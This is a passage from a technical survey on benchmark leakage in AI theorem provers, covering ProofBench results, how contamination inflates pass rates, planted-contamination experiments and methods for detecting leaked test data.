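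Vals AI, the evaluation company behind the benchmark, now runs it as ProofBench, with 100 public and 100 private problems. On October 29, 2026, *ProofBench* (2026) listed four systems that had proved all 100 private problems.

| System | Private problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 |
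| AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 |
| Aristotle | 86% | not recorded |

Vals AI warns that these scores are not comparable with those from earlier versions, so they don't show exactly how much provers improved after March. But a benchmark can become too easy even if its problems stay private. This one has four perfect scores and several at 99%, so it can no longer rank the strongest systems.

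The rankings below the top also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything, although it proved nearly everything it did submit. Aristotle uses its developer's own software, and Vals AI could not switch off its web search. Aristotle searched on 60 of the 100 problems. It solved all 40 of the others, so its overall score implies that it solved 46 of the 60. This suggests that it searched mostly on hard problems. Some of its proofs may also have drawn on solutions it found during the test, which no training cutoff can prevent.

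Rute wanted benchmarks to accept whole systems of this kind as well as language models alone, but comparing the two fairly is difficult. Aristotle and AlephProver could state helper lemmas outside the main proof, which the other models could not. AlephProver first scored 99%. Its developer, Logical Intelligence, said the spending limits had been lower than intended and asked for a second run with more money and time. That run produced one more proof, which cost $113. Vals AI reports all of this, so readers can judge how much the differences matter.

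Outsiders can read the testing code and try the public problems, but they can't examine the private statements for errors, look for the same exercises online, or check whether the proofs use a loophole. If the checker worked properly, the perfect scores show that all 100 statements are provable as written, though some could still be easier than the exercises they represent.

Hidden problems also become less secret with use. To test a commercial model through its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the problems to those servers. The developer could keep them and later train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the public could not rule this out. There is no sign that this happened with ProofBench, but the risk grows each time the evaluator tests another model from the same company on the same problems.

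Cost is another limit. ProofBench needs experts to write and review the statements, and every run costs money. Poiroux hoped for a solution less expensive to maintain than private evaluations. A hidden benchmark also depends on its owner more than a public one does, because only the owner can repair it. For this reason, Rute had argued that individual researchers and companies shouldn't own benchmarks.

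### Problems without a known solution

If nobody has proved a theorem, no proof of it can be in the training data. A correct proof of an open problem is therefore the strongest single piece of evidence that a prover can do more than recall. AI systems now solve open problems, sometimes with computer-checked proofs, so it is practical to test provers this way.

It is hard to be sure that a test problem is unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding those papers was useful, but it did not test GPT-5's ability to prove theorems.

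This case involved a literature search, not a formal prover, but a formal proof would not have shown whether the result was new, because Lean only checks that a proof is correct. A year earlier, Rute had suggested testing provers on the kind of questions people ask on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians. He added that some might already have answers that the person asking didn't know about. Evaluators who use an open problem as a test need to search the literature thoroughly, preferably before the prover starts.

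Unpublished work is harder to search for. Mathematicians discuss unfinished proofs with colleagues and increasingly with commercial AI tools, so an idea can reach an AI company before it appears in print. Only the company can check whether such conversations entered the training data. People can also agree that a theorem had no published proof but disagree about how much of the argument was the model's own.

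A new theorem may also not require a new method. Many human proofs combine standard techniques, and a model can do the same with techniques from papers in its training data. Reusing known techniques matters when testing whether a prover can invent a new approach, though it is not leakage by any ordinary definition. Jiang and colleagues cite *PriorProof* (2026), which proposes a measure of how novel a formal proof's techniques were at a given time.

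A more modest version of this option uses unfinished formal proofs. Public Lean projects contain many gaps marked with the placeholder `sorry`. Ravi and colleagues mention *SorryDB* (2026), a continually updated benchmark of these gaps. The problems come from ongoing work, and solving one helps the project, so this test meets more of Rute's demands than most. But the mathematics needed to fill a gap may already be known. If a project's contributors are following a published paper, the prover's task is again to translate an informal proof. Nobody has yet proved these statements in Lean, so some may also be false as written.

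That uncertainty makes pass rates on unsolved problems hard to interpret. If a prover solves 5 of 100 open problems, the other 95 may be too hard, false or impossible to prove from the usual axioms. A second prover that solves 5 of a different 100 may be much better or much worse. Even on the same list, once the first prover's solutions are published, those problems are no longer a fair test of any model trained later. A fair comparison would require both provers to attempt the same list before either team released its proofs.

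## How much leakage raises pass rates

Most published pass rates come from older public benchmarks, and new tests cannot correct them. How far we can trust these scores depends on how many theorems leaked and how much each leak helped the prover.

### The basic arithmetic

A pass rate is a weighted average. Let e be the share of benchmark theorems that were exposed in training, a the pass rate on those theorems, and c the pass rate on the rest. The reported rate is

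R = e·a + (1 − e)·c.

Now let a₀ be the rate the same model would have reached on the exposed theorems if its training data had not contained them. If exposure affects only those theorems, leakage has inflated the score by

e·(a − a₀).

Researchers who know which theorems leaked can measure the model's pass rate on those theorems (a) and on the others (c). To measure a₀, the pass rate on the leaked theorems had they not leaked, they would have to train a second model on cleaned data. They usually substitute c for a₀, which is right only if the leaked theorems are as hard as the others.

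Suppose 200 of 1,000 test theorems leaked, and a prover proves 70% of the leaked theorems and 50% of the rest, for a reported pass rate of 54%. The inflation depends on a₀, the share of the leaked theorems the prover would have proved without the leak. If the leaked theorems are of average difficulty, a₀ is 50% and the inflation is 4 points. If they are easier and a₀ is 65%, the inflation is 1 point. If they are harder and a₀ is 40%, the inflation is 6 points.

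Leakage cannot add more proofs than there are leaked theorems, so the share of leaked problems also limits how much the pass rate can rise. In *daVinci-Prover* (2026), the developers searched the 33.7 billion tokens of one training stage for problems from their evaluation benchmarks. They found 29 of 2,137 (1.36%) and removed them. Leaving them in could have raised the combined score by at most 1.36 percentage points. After standardizing symbols and hiding the theorem's name, the developers automatically confirmed a match only when the whole statement agreed. Any rewordings or translations they missed would raise this limit, as would other benchmark problems the model had seen in earlier stages.

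### An audit of one prover's training data

In their 2021 study of Proof Artifact Co-Training, Han and colleagues searched their pretraining data for the names of their 3,071 test theorems. For the theorem `nat.div_eq_sub_div`, for example, they searched for the string `div_eq_sub_div`. They found 595 of the names but did not check another 160, which contain no underscore and would probably appear in ordinary text.

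Many of the matches were harmless mentions, but some were in Lean files, and a few of those included a proof of the test theorem. The team did not count these separately. They dropped all 755 theorems and recalculated the scores. Their best model's score fell from 48.4% to 47.4%, and drops across their models ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 points.

These figures imply a pass rate for the dropped theorems:

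(3,071 × 48.4% − 2,316 × 47.4%) / 755 ≈ 51.5%.

The model did about 4 points better on the dropped theorems than on the rest, which amounts to 31 extra proofs. If leakage explains all 31, it raised the overall score by 1 point. The effect on individual theorems could still have been large. If only 60 of the 755 proofs had leaked, the model would have proved about half of those 60 theorems because of the leak.

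The 4-point gap might have nothing to do with leakage. Theorems whose names appear around the web may be easier because they are more basic than average. Running a fixed tactic search on the same 755 theorems would help settle this, since it cannot have memorized any proofs. The effect of leakage could also be larger than the gap. A search by name misses informal proofs, proofs from other proof assistants and theorems that have since been renamed. Any of these would raise the score on the 2,316 theorems the team treated as clean.

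Han and colleagues also sorted the test theorems by the date they were added to Lean's libraries. The best model proved 45.6% of the 1,350 theorems added after April 18, 2020. The team had collected its general web text by then. The model proved 43.3% of the 544 theorems added after September 11, 2020, when WebMath, the mathematical part of the corpus, was also complete.

| Date added | Test theorems | Pass rate |
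|---|---|---|
| Up to April 18, 2020 | 1,721 | about 51% |
| April 19 to September 11, 2020 | 806 | about 47% |
| After September 11, 2020 | 544 | 43.3% |

Leakage inflated the score of 48.4% by about 5 points if the newest theorems are otherwise as hard for the model as the rest. They may be harder, because newer theorems often rely on newer definitions, which appear in fewer training proofs. The second drop in the table is some evidence for this. The model did about 4 points better on the theorems in the middle row than on the newest ones, although the middle row could have leaked only through WebMath, where the team expected few usable Lean proofs. The gaps between neighboring rows are also small enough to be due to chance.

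The Coq results in *Rango* suggest an effect of similar size. The prover scored about 2 points lower on the two projects newer than its base model, and two variants that look up earlier proofs differently scored 1.4 and 1.0 points lower. If Proverbot9001's small drop on the newer projects reflects their difference in difficulty, leakage added about 1 point to the main version's score. If Tactician's improvement on them is the better measure of that difference, leakage added about 5 points.

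### The effect of many attempts

A model doesn't have to know a leaked proof by heart to benefit from it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that exposure to the proof raises this to 2%. If attempts are independent, the formula for pass@k gives these chances of proving it at least once:

| Attempts | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
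| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 15% | 14 |
| 128 | 12% | 92% | 80 |
| 1,024 | 64% | nearly 100% | 36 |
| 8,192 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |

Slight memorization that hardly affects pass@1 can determine whether a model proves a theorem at pass@128. With 8,192 attempts, the memorization no longer helps on that theorem, because the model would have found a proof anyway. On harder theorems, though, that many attempts increase the effect of leakage. If the model's chance of success per attempt is one in a million without exposure, the chance that at least one of 8,192 attempts succeeds is less than 1%. Exposure that raises the chance per attempt to 2% makes success almost certain.

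The inflation from a given leak therefore depends on the budget, and an estimate made at pass@1 may be far off at pass@128.

### How much of a miniF2F score leakage could explain

Even without knowing a₀, we can calculate the minimum share of unleaked theorems a prover must have solved to reach a given score. Hu and colleagues found public formal proofs for 84 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set. Suppose a prover scored 90%, or about 220 problems, and solved all 84 of these from memory. It must then have solved about 136 of the other 160, or 85%. Counting the later formalizations, which bring the exposed total to at least 91, lowers this only to 84%.

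The same calculation is of little use for weak provers. A prover that scores 40% has solved about 98 problems, so if it recalled all 84 proofs, it solved only 14 of the other 160, or 9%.

The calculation assumes perfect recall, which is extreme. COPRA solved only 70% of the problems whose proofs are in the benchmark's repository. But the calculation also understates leakage by treating the other 160 problems as clean. If informal solutions count as leakage, nearly the whole benchmark may be exposed.

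### Memory of similar proofs

Random splits like PISA's can also put near copies of test proofs in the training data. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Mathlib's file on quaternions, a number system that extends the complex numbers. Two neighboring theorems about the conjugates of slightly different products have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`.

To make such copying harder, the team created a second split in which each test proof uses at least one premise (an existing lemma or definition) that no training proof uses. They trained ReProver separately on each split and gave every method 10 minutes per theorem.

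| Method | Random split | Novel-premises split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a fixed set of heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overestimated their provers by using random splits, which let models prove seemingly difficult theorems by memorizing similar proofs. The quaternion example makes this plausible, but the drop in ReProver's score does not show how often it happens. The pass rate of the `tidy` tactic, which has no training data, fell by 78%, compared with 49% for ReProver. GPT-4's pass rate fell by 74%, although its training data was the same for both tests. The theorems in the second split must therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. One likely reason is that the split excludes theorems whose proofs need no premises, and such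 theorems tend to be easy.

A better experiment keeps the test theorems fixed and changes only the training data. Rango's developers did this when they compared held-out projects with held-out files. Training on neighboring files raised the score of the full version of Rango by 4.8 points, close to the higher of the two estimates for leakage.

### Natural leakage in informal mathematics

Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, tested four open models that solve problems in ordinary prose. Their developers had trained them on OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. Mathis took 50 problems from that collection and matched them with 50 new ones from offline textbooks, recent contests and his own writing.

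Together the models solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the new ones. Half of the benchmark's problems had been seen, so if the two halves are equally hard, leakage raised the overall score by 4 points. However, the 8-point gap was not statistically significant and appeared only on the easier problems. The models solved almost none of the AIME problems or the harder forum questions, whether or not the solutions had been in their training data.

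Comparisons by competition date give less consistent results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares written proofs of problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems, but only a fifth of the problems were newer than its cutoff. All the models did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but results on some other contests were mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varies from year to year. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of human-graded model proofs, includes a small experiment in which contamination mattered less than difficulty.

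### Planting copies of a test set

Researchers can avoid guessing about difficulty by adding test problems to the training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. They trained dozens of models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch and included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in the training text.

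Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as well as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, which would be about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum. These models had memorized the solutions, and their gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

The leak affected the models' predictions long before it affected their scores. After training on a single leaked copy, almost all the models predicted the test solutions better than the researchers estimated they could after any amount of training on clean data. A model can therefore be much more familiar with a solution than its score suggests.

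Common kinds of further training weakened the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training the contaminated models on fresh text, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also made heavily contaminated models worse at this, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized.

Randomness in the output, which developers control with a setting called temperature, had the largest effect on scores. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text.

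Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, used larger models and added the test questions near the end of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 52.0% to 64.9% and their 24-billion-parameter model from 52.2% to 79.8%. Neither came close to a perfect score, although some of the team's runs repeated the test data hundreds of times. They suggest that the other training text kept the models from memorizing everything. Scores also rose on some benchmarks they had not added to the training data. One version of the smaller model gained 17 points on CareQA, a set of health-care questions, so higher scores after contamination don't always come only from memorized answers.

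### Semantic duplicates

The planted test sets were copies, sometimes with the answer choices reordered. Real training data also contains semantic duplicates, which express the same problem in different words or code. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for these duplicates. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For two programming benchmarks, a second language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates.

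The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. It found at least one semantic duplicate for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The CodeForces rate fell to 28.4% when the researchers checked only the closest match for each problem instead of the closest 100. They counted a text as a duplicate even if it contained only part of the problem. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also included exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results.

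To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries for which they had found no duplicates in the training data. The ranges below cover several ways of rewriting the problems.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half |
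|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

The MuSR result exposes a weakness in the usual way of estimating leakage. Training on half of the problems raised the score by about 21 points on both halves. A researcher who compared only the seen and unseen problems would find a gap of less than 1 point and conclude that leakage had hardly mattered. If exposure also raises the pass rate on the other theorems, from c₀ to c, the total inflation is

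e·(a − a₀) + (1 − e)·(c − c₀).

The same problem affects the evidence from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which scored about the same on the half of miniF2F it had trained on as on the other half. Training on one half could have raised both scores.

Some of this improvement is legitimate. The model may have learned how to solve such mysteries, since Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote most of the worked answers it trained on. But its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve, so whatever it learned was narrow.

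Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller share of duplicates, based on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP problems. They made 5% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set semantic duplicates of MuSR problems. Olmo 3 scored 50.0% after fine-tuning on clean data alone. With the duplicates included, it scored 66.4% on the seen half and 54.4% on the unseen half. Qwen3, another open model, scored 53.6% after clean fine-tuning, and 65.6% on the seen half and 52.0% on the unseen half with duplicates. Both models improved on seen problems, but only Olmo 3 improved on unseen ones.

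### What carries over to formal proofs

None of these experiments planted formal proofs, so their numbers don't apply directly to provers. Repetition probably matters for provers too, since a model is more likely to recall a proof that appears hundreds of times in its training data than one that appears once. Developers usually remove duplicates, but they may then repeat some documents. Godey and colleagues, for example, started from English web data without near-duplicates, then repeated documents according to how often they had originally appeared. They also found that filters for high-quality web pages tend to favor leaked benchmark questions.

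Leakage could help more or less in Lean than on MATH because the two are graded differently. MATH's grader checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a memorized answer even if its reasoning is wrong. Lean rejects a whole proof over one wrong lemma name, but a prover can use the error message to repair the proof or let automated tactics fill the gap. A prover's ability also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had almost no mathematical ability to help them complete a partly memorized solution, whereas a strong prover that has memorized only the key idea may be able to work out the rest.

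Repeated attempts can also recover memorized proofs that a model rarely reproduces when sampling at random. Suppose a model reproduces a memorized proof 80% of the time at temperature zero but only 2% of the time at a higher temperature. With 128 independent attempts at the higher temperature, it would still succeed 92% of the time. The fragile recall in the MATH experiment is therefore less reassuring for provers that make hundreds of attempts.

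Proof length affects how much leakage raises pass rates in two opposite ways. According to Hu and colleagues, the known proofs in miniF2F average only three lines. Proofs that short are easy to memorize, but a good prover might find many of them unaided, so leaking them adds little. Remembering a 30-line proof would help more, but a proof that long is harder to reproduce exactly. Leakage probably helps most with short proofs that depend on an unusual lemma or substitution.

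The rates of semantic duplicates are the hardest results to transfer to theorem provers. Simple Python exercises have many near-equivalents online, while a specialized lemma in algebraic geometry may have none. Standard competition problems are probably closer to the Python exercises, because people repost and rewrite them. The 1.36% of problems found by exact matching for daVinci-Prover and the 77.5% for CodeForces come from different searches of different data. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the exposed share of a formal benchmark without searching a prover's own training data for semantic duplicates.

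### Faulty statements as a rival explanation

Mistakes in benchmark statements also distort pass rates, in either direction. In the audit described earlier, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found unprovable statements, which count as failures for every prover, and statements weaker than the original problems. One of the weaker statements requires only a proof of an inequality, although the original problem also requires determining when the two sides are equal. In an early version of another benchmark, CombiBench, one problem had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything. The provers the team tested scored lower on a version of ProofNet with such weakened statements repaired than on the original.

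These distortions can be as large as the estimated effects of leakage. The team's automatic checks certified between 0 and 13 defects in the full Lean versions of miniF2F, or up to 2.7% of the problems, but such checks miss many errors of meaning. In ProverBench, which has 325 problems, the checks certified 208 defects, mostly because its files introduce unproved axioms. A prover could cite one of these axioms instead of finding a proof, unless the evaluators forbid it.

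Faulty statements can make a prover seem to remember leaked proofs. A problem with an accepted formal proof must be provable as written, so any unprovable statements are among the problems without one. Suppose a prover remembers nothing and proves half of all correct statements, and 10% of the problems without a public proof are false as written. It will score 50% on the problems with public proofs and 45% on the others. This gap is slightly larger than the one in Han and colleagues' audit. Faulty statements cannot explain the audit's result, because all its test theorems came from Lean's libraries with accepted proofs. However, faulty statements could explain part of a similar gap on miniF2F.

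Evaluators can avoid this confusion by comparing only problems that someone has proved in the exact version being tested. Every problem in the current versions of miniF2F and PutnamBench has now been proved, although some statements may still be weaker than the originals.

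## How leakage is detected and what the tests miss

To estimate how much leakage raised a score, researchers first need to know which theorems leaked. What they can find out depends on whether they can examine the training data, the probabilities a model assigns to text, or only the proofs it writes. Training data gives the most direct evidence, but outsiders can seldom get it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on detection and found that none of the ten models at the top of one leaderboard in October 2024 came with a full account of its training data.

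### Searching the training data

The simplest way to detect leakage is to search the pretraining data for the names of test theorems. Han and colleagues audited their data this way, and Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, used names to clean theirs. Llemma's corpus includes about 1.1 billion tokens of Isabelle code and 286 million tokens of Lean. The team removed every Isabelle proof that shared a name with a theorem in PISA's test set. That set has only about 3,600 theorems, but the team had to remove more than 10,000, probably because different projects often use the same names. From the Lean code, they removed theorems that shared a name with LeanDojo's validation or test theorems, and they left out the miniF2F and ProofNet repositories altogether.

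A name search is cheap, but it catches unrelated theorems as well as missing renamed ones.

Searching for matching runs of text doesn't depend on names. Azerbayev and colleagues searched their corpus for 30-grams (runs of 30 consecutive words or symbols) from the test items of two benchmarks written in ordinary prose, MATH and a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. In the corpus's web pages, they found matches for 348 of MATH's 5,000 test problems (7%) but for only 34 of its solutions. They found almost no matches for GSM8K.

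The team then read 100 of the matches between a problem and a web page. Of these pages, 41 had no solution, nine had a solution with a missing or wrong answer, and 50 had the right answer. Only one of those 50 used the benchmark's own solution, so a search for the official solutions would have missed the other 49.

The team also compared Llemma's accuracy on problems with and without a match.

| MATH difficulty level | Problems with a match | Solved, with a match | Solved, without a match |
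|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The model does not do consistently better on the matched problems, so a match in the corpus doesn't show that it memorized the answer. But the comparison is a weak test of leakage overall, because many of the matched pages had no solution. The unmatched group may also include problems that appeared in the corpus in different words, which is why the team describes its count as a lower bound.

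Fuzzy matching allows for small differences in wording. Minerva's developers describe an early example in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They chose the 100 MATH problems that their 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with the most agreement between attempts, since these seemed most likely to have been memorized. They scored 500-character chunks of their mathematical web pages by similarity to each problem and answer, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation. Then they read the 250 highest-scoring documents. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. This is good evidence about those 100 problems, but BLEU measures shared wording, so a solution in different notation could have scored too low to be among the documents they read.

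### How a Lean theorem escapes a text search

Formal code makes these searches harder because people can write the same theorem and proof in many ways. One short test theorem in Lean 4 states that 2ab is at most a² + b², and the tactic `nlinarith` derives this from the fact that (a − b)² is never negative.

```lean
theorem two_mul_le_sum_sq (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
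```

Suppose the training data contains the same theorem under another name, and again with a different series of tactics:

```lean
theorem am_gm_two (x y : ℝ) :
    2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]

theorem two_mul_le_sum_sq (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b = (a - b) ^ 2 := by ring
  have h' : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
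  linarith
```

It also contains the Lean 3 original of the test theorem, which has Lean 3's punctuation and an older lemma name, `pow_two_nonneg`.

A search for the theorem's name misses `am_gm_two`, even though its proof differs only in the variables. Searching for the exact text of the proof or for 30-word runs misses all three versions. The test theorem and its proof total only 27 words when split at spaces, so a 30-word search would miss even an identical copy unless it handled short items separately. The known proofs in miniF2F are also short, so the same problem arises there. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies, but a run such as `a ^ 2 + b ^ 2` also appears in many unrelated files. When Azerbayev and colleagues repeated their search on MATH with 20-grams, they found some false matches.

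None of these searches would find the sentence "since (a − b)² ≥ 0, we have a² + b² ≥ 2ab", which contains the entire proof.

A better approach is to compare what the statements mean. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) introduce BEq+, a program for judging whether a model has translated a theorem into Lean correctly. It takes two formal statements and tries to prove each from the other with a fixed set of tactics. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent in a trivial sense, since each can be proved on its own, so BEq+ limits how far the tactics can use other results in the library. On 3,752 translations the team labeled by hand, 98% of those BEq+ accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48% of the correct ones.

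A developer could look for leaked statements with a program that checks whether two formal statements are equivalent. Changed names and variables would not prevent a match, as they do in a text search. But the program might still miss half of the equivalent statements, and both statements would have to compile in the same version of Lean, which rules out unported Lean 3 files. Checking every pair of test and training theorems would also take too long, so a faster search would have to select likely matches first. The embedding search that Spiesberger and colleagues used on Olmo 3's data could do that. The program compares only statements, so it would not detect leaked informal proofs.

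### Perplexity and n-gram accuracy

Researchers who can't see the training data may still be able to see the probability a model assigns to each token. For a text of t tokens, the usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Low perplexity on a test set is not enough to show leakage. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Models usually predict text they have trained on better than new text, but they also predict easy text well, and much Lean code is easy to predict because it repeats the same few commands. Researchers therefore need something to compare the perplexity with.

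In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each benchmark and measured how much worse a model did on them than on the original. They used two metrics, perplexity and n-gram accuracy. For n-gram accuracy, they cut each text at five random points and checked whether the model continued with exactly the next few tokens. N-gram accuracy also works on closed models that return only text.

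In one worked example, a model predicts 38.47% of five-token sequences correctly in the original training problems and 21.52% in the rewordings, a relative drop of 44%. The method calculates the drop for the test problems in the same way and subtracts it from the drop for the training problems. A large positive difference suggests that the model has learned the training problems unusually well, and a large negative difference suggests the same about the test problems.

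Xu and colleagues applied this to 31 models, using GSM8K and MATH, and concluded that about half may have trained on the benchmarks' training problems. Developers may legitimately do that, but the researchers want them to disclose it. The results on individual problems were more worrying, as the small model Qwen-1.8B correctly completed all five sequences in 223 of GSM8K's training problems and in 25 of MATH's test problems.

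The method can miss leakage when both halves of a benchmark leak, because the two drops may then be about equal, as they would be if neither half had leaked. This is likely for miniF2F, whose validation and test problems have been public in the same repository since 2021. N-gram accuracy on single problems can partly make up for this, but only if the model saw the text in the same format. Aquila2-34B was accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, yet it scored poorly on n-gram accuracy. It wrote "The answer is" where the benchmark has "####" before an answer, apparently because its training copy was formatted differently. N-gram accuracy measured on the Lean 4 text of miniF2F could likewise miss leakage in a prover that had learned the proofs in Lean 3.

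Formal proofs are harder to paraphrase than ordinary text. A program can rename variables and hypotheses without breaking a proof, but it can't reword a tactic or the name of a library lemma. Unusual variable names may also make the code harder to predict for a model that has never seen the theorem, which would look like leakage in a test that compares the model's predictions on the original and the paraphrase.

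### The ordering test

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) avoid paraphrasing by changing only the order of the problems. A model that has trained on a benchmark file may have learned which problem follows which, and may therefore assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. This difference isn't expected in a model that hasn't seen the file, provided that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering was equally likely.

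The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the model is independent of the dataset. If it is true and the dataset is exchangeable, the probability that the model assigns to the published order has the same distribution as the probability it assigns to a random shuffle. The simplest version of the test compares the published order with m shuffles and calculates

p = (number of shuffles the model finds more likely + 1) / (m + 1).

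With 99 shuffles, a model that prefers the published order to all of them gets p = 0.01. An uncontaminated model would do this only once in a hundred tests. Very small p-values require a huge number of shuffles, so the team designed a faster version:

1. Divide the benchmark into shards, which are groups of neighboring problems. The team used 50.
2. For each shard, calculate the log-probability the model assigns to the problems in their published order.
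3. Shuffle the problems within the shard many times and calculate the average log-probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order.
5. Average the differences over all shards, and use a one-sided t-test to see whether the result is reliably above zero.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold α chosen in advance, such as 0.05.

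If the assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm is close to α in large samples, whatever the model's size or ability. No other method that works without the training data has a similar guarantee.

To see how much leakage the test could detect, Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 problems, in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The test identified every set that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection was reliable down to around four copies. They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leakage. The main exception was Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, with p = 0.001. The team calls this result borderline because about 30 tests at the 5% level should produce one or two false alarms by chance, and even a p-value this small is less surprising among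 that many tests.

Formal benchmarks often break the test's main assumption, which is that the problems are in an arbitrary order. In a library such as Mathlib, later theorems build on earlier ones, so any competent model should give the library's order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A collection listed by year or topic has a similar problem. Fu and colleagues also doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks. Benchmark makers could fix this by shuffling the problems before release and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. For existing benchmarks, researchers can run the test on a model that can't have seen the data, as Oren and colleagues did with one trained only on biomedical papers. If such a model also gives the published order a higher probability, the order isn't arbitrary.

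miniF2F's test set is about a quarter the size of most of the planted sets, so the test would probably need more copies of it in the training data to detect it. The test also detects only the benchmark file itself. If the training data contained every proof on a separate web page, the model would not learn the order of the problems, and the test would miss the leak.

### Whether examples help or hurt

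Language models usually predict a text better after seeing a similar one. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use this to test for leakage. Their method, CoDeC, works as follows:

1. Measure the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of one item in the dataset.
2. Put another random item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
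3. Repeat this for every item.
4. Report the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the extra example.

One test for leakage adds an example from a dataset to the model's prompt and checks whether its predictions on the rest of the dataset improve. They should improve if the dataset is new to the model, because the example teaches it the dataset's style and format. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example teaches it little and may disrupt its recall.

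Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It scored a dataset the model had trained on higher than one it hadn't 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% for a method based on the model's average loss. The comparison may make CoDeC look somewhat better than it is, because the unseen datasets were newer and often of a different kind from the seen ones. But the team also fine-tuned four models on datasets of both kinds, and the scores rose above 90% every time. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so even miniF2F is large enough.

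The team treats scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the team recommends comparing several models on the same dataset.

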